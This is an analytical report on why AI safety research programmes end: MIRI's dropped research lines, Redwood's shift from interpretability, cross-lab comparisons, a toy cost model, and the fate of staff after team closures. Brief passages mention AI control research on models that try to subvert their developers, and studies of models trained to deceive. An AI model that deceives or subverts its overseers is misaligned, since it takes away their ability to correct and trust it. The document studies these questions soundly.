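The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has given up two lines of alignment research since 2020, and lack of money explains neither decision. MIRI has no products to sell, unlike Anthropic, where the need to release products may have influenced the interpretability team's change of priorities. A safety program can evidently end without commercial pressure if the people in charge stop believing it will succeed in time.

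MIRI had changed course before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It made mathematical research its main work in 2013.

### Agents that are part of their world

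In its mathematical program, Agent Foundations, MIRI studied how an ideal agent should reason if it is part of the world it reasons about. A Go-playing system faces an easier problem, because the board is separate from the system and small enough to represent completely. An AI system acting in the real world is smaller than its surroundings, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another. The central problems listed in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) include logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but hasn't yet.

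Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including every digit of pi. A real computer has to calculate those digits. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to claims like "this digit of pi is a 7" before doing the calculation. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, where a contract on a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true. The method sets prices so that no trader with realistic computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose it kept pricing the contract for a 7 at 30 cents, for one distant digit after another. About a tenth of the digits are sevens, so a trader who sold every contract would collect 30 cents, pay out 10 on average and gain 20 cents per sale. The prices therefore have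 to settle near 10 cents.

Another problem concerned an agent that builds a successor. If the agent reasons by mathematical proof, it would like to know that any action its successor proves safe really is safe. But if both use the same system of proof, $T$, they run into Löb's theorem:

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T\vdash P$$

Here $T\vdash P$ means $T$ proves the statement $P$, and $\Box P$ is the statement that such a proof exists. The agent can prove "if my successor proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe itself. So it can't approve in advance the conclusions it is building the successor to reach.

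MIRI didn't expect to build an AI system directly from such results. Nate Soares, who ran the institute for several years, called their purpose "deconfusion", which he described as learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics. But progress was hard to show. Soares (2018) conceded in *2018 Update* that the evidence for it consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations.

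### A private search for new foundations

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy approach, which Soares described publicly in 2018. Neural networks are normally trained by gradient descent, and MIRI wanted an alternative that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. Its researchers also tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. This let MIRI hire engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician that Agent Foundations needed. By the end of 2019 it had added eight researchers in two years and expected to have 20 by February.

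MIRI kept most of this work private under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", which meant that results stayed inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares thought that half-finished ideas would be little use to outsiders and that explaining them would slow the team down. He also worried that a better theory of how to build alignable AI might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Researchers who shared this worry reported avoiding whole areas of thought, and they found it easier to think once they knew their ideas would stay private.

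Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get outside scientific criticism and show donors that the work deserved their money. But he was confident about the research itself, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

### The verdict in 2020

Two years later Soares judged that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) attributes this partly to a sense that they were "moving too slowly", given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares was unsure whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

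MIRI did not drop the research for lack of money. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given it $4.38 million that year. MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser, partly because of support like this and partly because it had no settled plan to show donors. Its annual spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2025), so it shrank after the leadership had lost hope in the research.

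Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began new experiments. Meanwhile, Agent Foundations researchers kept publishing. In 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework that does not take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one has may be at least slightly wrong.

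Outsiders know the general aims of MIRI's private research and Soares's verdict on it, but they can't check whether the idea or its execution was at fault. Somebody who has a similar idea today may repeat MIRI's mistakes without knowing it. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team published its experiments along with its negative results on SAEs, so critics could argue about what had failed.

Donors have the same difficulty. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked for a list of its recent outputs and what they had cost. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments on MIRI's appeal that the big research push had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The admission is believable because the employee was defending MIRI while it was raising money. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so the remark may also cover later attempts to save it.

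### Policy ahead of research

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic. Politicians and the public had also taken its warnings more seriously than it had expected. MIRI thought the policy plan would probably fail too, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

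Commercial pressure affected this decision indirectly. MIRI had no product to protect, but competition among companies to release better models led its leaders to think they had less time.

MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was still the institute's greater strength over the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work, and technical research that would help regulators write safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at the labs than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

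The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and MIRI's administrative support, but decided against both. It thanked the team for some "stellar work" and said the members would continue as independent researchers.

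Becoming independent was hard. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. When he wrote it, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. This was a closure, since nobody at MIRI took over the team's work.

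By December 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a technical governance team, which studies questions such as how countries could monitor a halt. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its 2026 budget was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for "research", but that heading now covered mostly governance.

MIRI still attracted large donations after the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, raised $3.4 million, more than any of its previous fundraisers but well short of the $6 million target. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. In mid-2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily AI news service and listed six new governance papers. As of early December 2026, the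 most recent posts on MIRI's website were mainly policy memos and public appeals.

### Redwood's exit from interpretability

Redwood Research, another nonprofit, dropped its early interpretability program at least partly because it could not tell how good its results were. Its researchers produced the 2022 explanation of a small language model that Leo Gao later compared with OpenAI's sparse circuits. They also developed causal scrubbing, a way to test such explanations. It stops the model from using any pattern in its input that the explanation does not mention, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

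Two of Redwood's explanations scored about 20% and 50%. One of its researchers admitted not knowing how to interpret these scores, since a low one could mean that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but left out many small factors. The researcher wanted to judge explanations by whether they helped with a practical task, much as Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later did. Redwood then shifted from this work towards AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their developers.

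Redwood may have had reasons to change direction besides the scientific problem of measurement. It had grown quickly and then lost about ten people through layoffs and resignations. It had also largely abandoned an earlier project on adversarial training, in which researchers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Redwood's exit from interpretability did limited damage to the field because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had their own teams.

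### Evidence or a forecast

There is a good case that MIRI stopped honestly. Its leaders ended projects they had started themselves, and they admitted failure while they still had money to continue. They had said in 2018 that they were in a hurry, so they did not invent that urgency later to excuse poor results. For the private program, they had about three years of disappointing work as evidence, although nobody else could inspect it.

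The case is weaker for Agent Foundations. MIRI did not report that this research had failed, and the employee who judged the private push a failure called the mathematical team "a slam dunk at the time". The main change was in the forecast of how much time was left. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6. Soares and Yudkowsky may have expected less time than that, but the median would have given the team until about 2032. Nobody knew whether the theory would take longer than that.

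A reader of the 2024 update thought MIRI was giving up on too little evidence. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. On this view, slow progress by such a small group is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved, and the sensible response is to fund more people with different ideas. This doesn't mean Agent Foundations was the right approach, but the field risked losing original work when one of the few institutions paying for it withdrew.

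The line restarted in 2026, when Garrabrant and Demski joined a new five-person Agent Foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit founded by researchers from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows that theoretical alignment work had found a large backer. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder in 2020. Resolution combines theory with experiments and plans to automate much of its research. It thinks mathematical rigour will help people decide which automated results to trust.

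The new team is studying concepts, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory. Jeremy Gillen, a member of the team, largely accepts MIRI's premise in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay it above technical safety research. He still sees value in continuing to "chip away" at the theory in case there is more time. Garrabrant and Demski had waited about two years for an institution that would pay a team to work on it.

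## How labs decide: the cases compared

Few of the cases have a single cause. The table lists who decided to end each line of research, the reasons given and what became of the work.

| Case | Who decided | Stated reason | Reported reason | Type of ending | Did the work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI robotics, 2020 | Wojciech Zaremba, its leader | Too little robot data, and a faster route to AGI | None | Closure | Yes, after about four years |
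| Everyday Robots, 2023 | Alphabet | Cost | None | Closure, though some staff moved | Part of it continued at Google |
| OpenAI robotics, 2026 | OpenAI's leadership | General-purpose models could control robots | None | Dispersal | Continued in other teams, by OpenAI's account |
| AlphaFold, 2025–26 | Google DeepMind's leadership | A new strategy built around Gemini | None | Dispersal | Continued at Isomorphic Labs and elsewhere |
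| Meta's protein group, 2023 | Meta | None specific to the team | A preference for AI that earns money | Closure | Yes, at a startup |
| Superalignment, 2024 | OpenAI's leadership | Safety work fits better inside other research teams | Refused compute, and Ilya Sutskever's lost influence | Dispersal | Partly, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Preparedness, 2026 | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI denies ending the team | Streamlining | Disputed | Continued under separate leaders |
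| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, 2025 | The researchers | Poor results on practical tasks | None | Redirection | Partly |
| Interpretability at Anthropic, 2026 | The team, by its own account | Urgent safety work | None | Redirection | Some basic science continues |
| MIRI's private research, 2020 | Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Slow progress and little hope of success | None | Closure | No |
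| MIRI's Agent Foundations, 2024 | Soares and Yudkowsky | Results unlikely to come in time | None | Closure | Yes, at Resolution in 2026 |
| Redwood's interpretability program | Redwood | Results too hard to judge | None | Redirection | Continued at other labs |

In about half of these cases, the people who ended the work had led or sponsored it. These cases include all the redirections, while executives ordered all the confirmed dispersals. This is partly because a research leader can change a team's method but usually can't move its members to another department. Researchers mostly explained their decisions by naming a result or forecast that had changed their minds, which outsiders can examine, whereas executives mostly described a strategy or a new structure, which is much harder to check.

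### Which causes the cases can separate

In every company case, the abandoned line competed with other uses for compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. The projects that survive compete for the same pool, so competition alone can't explain why a lab ended one line and kept another. MIRI also ended two lines, though it had no customers to serve.

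Zaremba's decision to stop OpenAI's robotics work depended on both the shortage of data and the comparison with language models, because the shortage made robotics look slow next to them. The shortage alone did not force OpenAI to stop. Google's robotics researchers faced much the same shortage and carried on, and OpenAI later returned to robotics and paid people to collect the data.

Negative results are a similar case. Anthropic's interpretability team had access to Google DeepMind's disappointing findings on sparse autoencoders but still kept full understanding as its main goal for longer. When the team changed course, Lindsey gave mainly other reasons. Conversely, Zaremba closed OpenAI's robotics team while its robot hand was still improving. Poor results probably did matter at DeepMind, where the researchers had chosen the test themselves.

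Only the AlphaFold team had reached its goal. *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) links the team's breakup to Google's focus on Gemini. The breakup came about five years after the team succeeded, which favours that explanation over the idea that Google closed the team because its work was done. Meta's cut also shows that a company may cut a protein team before it finishes.

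A protector's departure has no consistent effect on a research line. Superalignment weakened after Sutskever lost influence, and AGI Readiness ended when Miles Brundage left. But OpenAI advertised more robotics jobs in the months after Caitlin Kalinowski resigned, and John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic after DeepMind had already reassigned many of his AlphaFold colleagues. Work is as vulnerable when its protector stays but loses faith in it as when the protector resigns. Zaremba, Soares and Yudkowsky all ended work they had once championed.

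No case isolates the effect of a planned stock market listing. OpenAI dispersed its Superalignment team two years before its 2026 reorganisations, so it could break up a safety team without that pressure. In 2026, preparations for the listing coincided with Astra's success at controlling robots, faster model releases and the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also paused training and accepted expensive new monitoring that year, which doesn't look like simple cost-cutting. A comparison with a similar lab that had no plans to list would help, but the cases don't include one.

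The closure of MIRI's Agent Foundations team is the best evidence that shorter timelines can end a research line, because neither a rival product nor a reported failure explains it. But OpenAI gave the possible arrival of superintelligence within the decade as a reason to start its Superalignment team. A short forecast can therefore help or hurt a research line, depending on whether people think they can finish the work in time. People who share the forecast can still disagree about a particular line, as Jeremy Gillen did when he joined Resolution's team.

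### An illustrative model of the decision

All seven causes can affect the same comparison. Suppose a lab continues a research line only if

$$p\,V > R$$

where $p$ is the line's chance of success, $V$ is what success would be worth to the lab, and $R$ is what the same compute would earn elsewhere. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. They start with a line that survives and then change one thing at a time.

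| Change | $p$ | $V$ | $R$ | $pV$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 300 | 50 | 60 | Continue |
| A rival use becomes more profitable | 20% | 300 | 80 | 60 | Stop |
| Data is missing, or results are poor | 10% | 300 | 50 | 30 | Stop |
| The team has already reached its main goal | 20% | 100 | 50 | 20 | Stop |
| The team has less time to finish | 10% | 300 | 50 | 30 | Stop |
| A protector leaves, and managers become more doubtful | 15% | 300 | 50 | 45 | Stop |
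| Before a listing, the lab gives less weight to distant payoffs | 20% | 200 | 50 | 40 | Stop |

Poor results and a shorter deadline have identical rows in the table, so someone who sees only that the lab stopped can't tell which was responsible. When someone who protected a research line leaves, the research may be as promising as before, and only the managers' estimate of it has changed.

A safety research line might have a 10% chance of success, and success might be worth $300 million to the lab through more reliable products, a better reputation and fewer accidents that the lab would have to pay for. The line's expected value to the lab is then $30 million. The lab drops it because the compute would earn $50 million elsewhere.

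Success would be worth far more to society, say $5 billion, because it would mostly protect people who are not the lab's owners or customers, and other labs could copy the method. The line's expected value to society is therefore $500 million. Serving customers with the same compute might be worth $150 million to society, including what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If the lab drops the line, it gains $20 million and society loses $350 million. A payment of slightly more than $20 million would change the lab's decision.

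A real lab's $V$ may be higher than an estimate based on its profits, since its leaders may care about safety for its own sake and a catastrophe would harm them too. Because nobody knows $p$ for most alignment research, the model can't be used to decide whether a lab should have kept a particular team, though it is useful for showing how private and social value differ.

The simple comparison leaves out the cost of restarting. Suppose each year of work on the safety line has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $300 million to the lab. A product race raises the return on rival uses to $50 million in the first of four years, after which the return falls to $20 million a year. If the lab breaks up the team, it must spend $35 million to hire and train another. Each success is again worth $5 billion to society, and rival uses are worth three times as much to society as to the lab.

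| Choice | Value to the lab over four years | Value to society over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Continue throughout | 4 × 30 = 120 | 4 × 500 = 2,000 |
| Stop for one year, then restart | 50 + 3 × 30 − 35 = 105 | 150 + 3 × 500 − 35 = 1,615 |
| Stop for good | 50 + 3 × 20 = 110 | 150 + 3 × 60 = 330 |

The lab does best by continuing, even on its own terms. But if its managers compare returns one year at a time, they will stop the line in the first year, because 30 is less than 50. They will then have no reason to restart it. With $n$ years left and a restart cost of $K$, restarting pays only if

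$$n(pV-R)>K$$

and here the left side is 3 × (30 − 20) = 30, which is less than 35. A product race that lasted one year has ended the line for good, although the lab would have kept a team that was still running. OpenAI's return to robotics fits the same rule, since advances elsewhere had made success likelier by 2025 and robots more valuable, enough to justify the cost of a new team.

Gan's model is more realistic in one respect, because a lab can take compute for safety from either its customers or capability research, which makes models more powerful. In Gan's main scenario, capability research starts with 50% of the compute, customers with 45% and safety with 5%. Capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for it, so halving that compute slows progress to about 71% of its former speed. Gan finds that the lab loses less by taking compute from capability research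 if customers would receive less than 63.5% of the compute once that research was finished. One leading lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that much going to research, a lab loses less by cutting research than by cutting customer services, even if customers could later use all the compute that research freed.

Gan also finds that a lab should use more of its safety compute early, relative to what customers get, because early knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. On one reading, OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team put most of the compute in the fourth year, nearly the opposite. In Gan's main scenario, using compute early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan built that scenario from other people's judgements of risk, so the direction of the result is more reliable than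 its size.

### Research on stopping projects

Management researchers have mostly studied the opposite mistake, escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a failing project despite clear signs that it would be better to stop. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined the results of studies from a field then more than 35 years old to compare the many proposed causes, including optimism. In *The effect of optimism bias on the decision to terminate failing projects*, Meyer (2014) tested 345 people involved in project decisions and found that those who were too optimistic about a project, or about its benefits after completion, were more likely to persist with it.

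Past mistakes also affect these decisions. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester asked 126 managers to imagine reviewing a new airbag sensor. The company had already allocated €15.68 million to it and needed another €3 million to launch it. The forecasts missed all three of the company's targets, and the expected profit of €250,000 a year would take 12 years to cover the launch alone, so the managers should have stopped the project.

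Before deciding, each manager read about an earlier mistake. Half read that they had supported a brake sensor that failed. The others read that they had advised against one and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. Managers who read about the missed success were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was small to moderate, and funding a hypothetical car part is very different from funding alignment research. Still, the experiment suggests how a lab's history could make its managers too patient or too hasty.

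Labs have more trouble recognizing that they abandoned a good idea too early when the idea concerns safety. A company that gives up a good product idea may find out when a competitor sells the product, but nothing may happen for years after it gives up a good safety method. Even after an accident, it would be hard to prove that the abandoned research would have prevented it. Labs therefore have many more chances to regret keeping a safety project too long than dropping one too early.

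Nickel and colleagues also summarise two experiments with a total of 208 participants. People persisted most with goals they had set themselves, less with goals assigned to them and least with goals they had inherited. A new executive may therefore find it easier to drop a safety program than its founder would. The same finding makes Zaremba's, Soares's and Yudkowsky's decisions a little more credible as judgements about the research, since people in their position tend to hold on too long.

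We can't tell from the known cases whether labs more often quit too early or persist too long, because nearly all of them involve research that was abandoned. A team that persists with a poor idea rarely makes the news. Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders in early 2024 may have been an example of such persistence. The team's later practice of checking curiosity-driven work after about two weeks is a sensible way to avoid persisting too long. It would be a poor rule for research that needs several years to produce its first result, because such research looks much the same for a long time whether it is failing or just slow.

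### The decline of science in large companies

Companies were giving up basic research long before the present AI labs existed. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that scientists at large companies published less in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006, and that the value attributable to their research fell. The value attributable to technical knowledge, measured through patents, stayed about the same.

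The economists thought it unlikely that the trend arose mainly because companies did as much science as before but published less of it. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, connected the trend with globalisation and with companies narrowing their range of business. It did not find that science had become less useful for innovation. Large companies seemed to value the products of science but not the research that led to them.

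In the model's terms, $V$ fell while the value to society did not. A company in many businesses is more likely than a narrower one to have a use for an unexpected discovery. Meta's protein group fits this explanation well, because its research was more useful to drug companies than to Meta.

Every AI lab needs its products to behave well, so it has commercial reasons to fund the safety work that its next model requires. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and later made chatbots more useful. The commercial reasons are much weaker for research on systems that may be years away, or on dangers that would fall mostly on other people.

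### What the companies publish

Counting papers is one way to see these incentives at work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It covers research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. Delaney, Guest and Williams included papers on the companies' websites, and papers on a public preprint server if the first author worked at one of the companies and the title contained certain safety terms. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the one area that fitted it best.

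| Area | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
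| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build AI on safer foundations than current methods | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of bad behaviour to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Use models safely even if they are misaligned | 0 |

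The top two areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues also considered how much each area would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback had clear benefits for products. Within that area, they expected companies to prefer ready-to-use methods over those that still needed years of research.

They identified three neglected areas where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Model organisms carry a legal risk, because a company that has shown how its own models might deceive people may find it harder to defend itself against a charge of negligence. In such cases $V$ could be negative, and a lab might avoid the research even if compute were free.

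Safety by design includes the kind of theory that MIRI's Agent Foundations team worked on, so the three companies were publishing almost nothing in this field when MIRI, historically one of the field's main supporters, withdrew. The British government covered part of the gap through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which was putting £59 million into AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

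The count has several weaknesses, some of which the researchers point out. It gives a short paper the same weight as a huge project, and it misses unpublished work. Companies have good reason to keep some robustness research private, because attackers could learn from it. The zero for multi-agent safety is too low, since DeepMind had done relevant work that fell outside the search. An error in the code also left some papers out of the first version, but the researchers corrected it.

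The figures are now out of date. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to study models deliberately trained to deceive, one of the subjects companies had seemed unlikely to take up.

A newer count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), used a broader definition of safety and reached a different conclusion about what was missing. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the original three, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, 383 with company authors and 795 from universities. That is about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', assuming the study lists its other papers separately, as its totals imply.

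The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only about 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice, compared with 6% at the universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons not to study or publicise harms from products they already sell. Outside researchers have fewer such reasons, but they lack records of how people use those products.

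Delaney and colleagues found little work on distant or speculative dangers, and Strauss and colleagues found little on harms happening now. Both gaps are consistent with companies favouring safety research that helps them release the next model. Neither study proves that motive, because researchers also choose subjects for scientific reasons, and universities neglected some of the same problems.

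The more recent *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, but it tracks safety research by conference and year rather than by employer, so it does not settle what companies have done since. Even a current count by company would be slow to show that a lab had ended a research line, because papers can appear after a team has disbanded, as two of the Superalignment team's did.

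## What happens to staff and work after a team closes

When a lab closes a research team, the team's papers remain available and most of its members find other jobs. The rest of what the team built up is easier to lose, partly because nobody wrote much of it down.

### What a closure destroys

Economists who study inventors call the main loss team-specific capital. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2023) describe it as what collaborators know, including things they have never put into words, and the relationships that let them use that knowledge together. In an AI team, it might include knowing which settings make a training run fail, which exciting results turned out to be bugs, and whom to ask about either. When one person leaves a working team, the employer has a reason to hire a replacement, and the remaining members can teach that person. After a closure, the lab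 no longer has that reason, and the people who could have done the teaching are busy with other work.

A team's code may also be of little use elsewhere because it depends on the lab's own systems for storing and running models. Neel Nanda ran into this problem when he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. He found the public tools for looking inside language models so frustrating that he wrote his own library, *Transformer Lens*, taking many of its core features from Garcon, a tool Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built inside Anthropic. The library lets researchers record and change any of a model's internal activations as it runs. It gave outsiders a way of working they had lacked, but only on open models such as GPT-2, not on Anthropic's own.

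Researchers who join a rival lab can work on its unreleased models, but they can't rerun their earlier experiments on the unreleased models at their old lab. If they get a different result at the new lab, they may not know whether the method or the model caused it. This problem is worst for research on how a behaviour develops during training, which needs copies of one model saved at many stages.

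Closing a team wastes more unfinished work when its projects are long. Suppose ten researchers each work on one project at a time, and the lab closes the team on an arbitrary date. On average, each project will be half done. If projects take three months, the closure wastes about 15 person-months of work, and if they take two years, it wastes 120. When a team is dispersed, its members may have time to complete nearly finished projects, which would explain how two Superalignment papers came out after the team had closed. A project in its first year is much easier to drop, and outsiders may never learn that it existed.

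Closing a team also removes a place for newcomers to learn. Anthropic credits its public circuit-tracing library to two research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Beginners can do work like this only where experienced people have time to guide them. Other entry routes have narrowed too. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimates that 12 large technology companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, and it warns of a shortage of leaders in five to ten years. The estimate covers all kinds of graduate jobs, and most of the companies are not AI labs, so it is only a rough guide to how hard it is to start in safety research. Still, a research line that needs 10 or 15 years will need people who are students when it begins.

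### What other people can pick up

Public tools can outlast their creators' interest in them. Nanda moved to Google DeepMind, and Bryce Meyer now maintains Nanda's *TransformerLens* library, which works with more than 50 open models, according to its page. The library still needs a maintainer because each new type of model can break old code.

Researchers who change labs can take a whole approach with them. Before Anthropic existed, Jared Kaplan worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data, compute and size. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how this work became the basis of Anthropic's strategy after the company's founders left OpenAI, which also kept using it. The research line therefore continued at both labs. Olah's interpretability work and Jan Leike's alignment work also continued at Anthropic.

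Scaling laws are useful to anyone who builds language models, which helps researchers continue that work at a new employer. A safety agenda may be less welcome there, and the researcher who led it may have lost interest. Lilian Weng, once OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, left in November 2024 and cofounded the startup Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that Weng was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. Some of that work may concern safety, but a list of researchers and their employers would show only that an experienced safety researcher had returned.

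### What happened to inventors

The best evidence on what happens to researchers after a team breaks up comes from patents. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024) followed American inventors whose employers went bankrupt at some point, using data from 1980 to 2015. They compared inventors whose employers had already failed with those whose employers had not failed yet. Inventors were on average 3% to 4% less productive in the ten years after a bankruptcy than in the ten years before, and the drop was largest in the first three years. Teams were also more likely to break up in the year of the bankruptcy and the year after.

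The losses were larger for inventors who depended on their colleagues. Those who had shared all their patents with colleagues at the failed company had a 6% larger fall in patents and a 10% larger fall in citations per patent than those who had shared none. Inventors who worked only in teams were also 12 percentage points less likely to be filing patents two years later, although they had been the more productive group on average before the bankruptcy.

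The damage was smaller when former teammates moved to the same new employer, or when another industrial company bought their bankrupt employer. It was larger in states that enforced non-compete agreements, which limit where people can work after they leave. That finding may apply to AI, since Fortune (2025) reported that labs were using strict non-competes to keep elite researchers.

A study of inventors whose collaborators died suggests that lost partnerships cause much of the harm. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records for all American patent inventors from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after a co-inventor died prematurely, the survivor's citation-weighted patents were down 15% and earnings were down 4%. The effect came from close-knit teams. It was larger than the effect of bankruptcy, as one would expect, because people whose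 team has broken up can still call one another.

Closing a team at an AI lab should typically harm staff less than a bankruptcy would. The lab is usually rich and growing, it often offers the staff other work, and former teammates may still see each other. But patent counts don't show whether anyone continues the research, which matters most for a research line. An engineer who switches from brake sensors to batteries and files as many patents as before looks unharmed in this data, even if nobody works on brake sensors any more. Similarly, a superalignment researcher who moves to product safety may publish just as much, but on a different question.

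### How many people leave

Only Daniel Kokotajlo's figure covers safety staff specifically. By his count, about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained in August 2024. He described the exits to Goldman as "people sort of individually giving up". He had left that April, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues for the later departures, though readers can check part of his count against Goldman's list of eight names.

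Wider surveys give some idea of how unusual that loss was. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of each lab's new employees stayed at least two years. Zeki Data, a British research company, used public information to count researchers and engineers at ten companies, and Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Still there two years after joining | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
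|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | No figure |

SignalFire's figures cover every kind of job and depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately. Its 2026 report gives no new retention figures for individual labs. Zeki's data excludes managers and may miss people who keep a low profile.

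If OpenAI loses 33% of its new employees over two years at a steady pace, it loses about 18% a year. At that rate, five or six of Kokotajlo's 30 people would have left within a year, but he counted 14 departures in less than a year. The comparison is rough because longer-serving staff may leave at a different rate from new ones, but the size of the gap suggests that something was driving out safety staff in particular.

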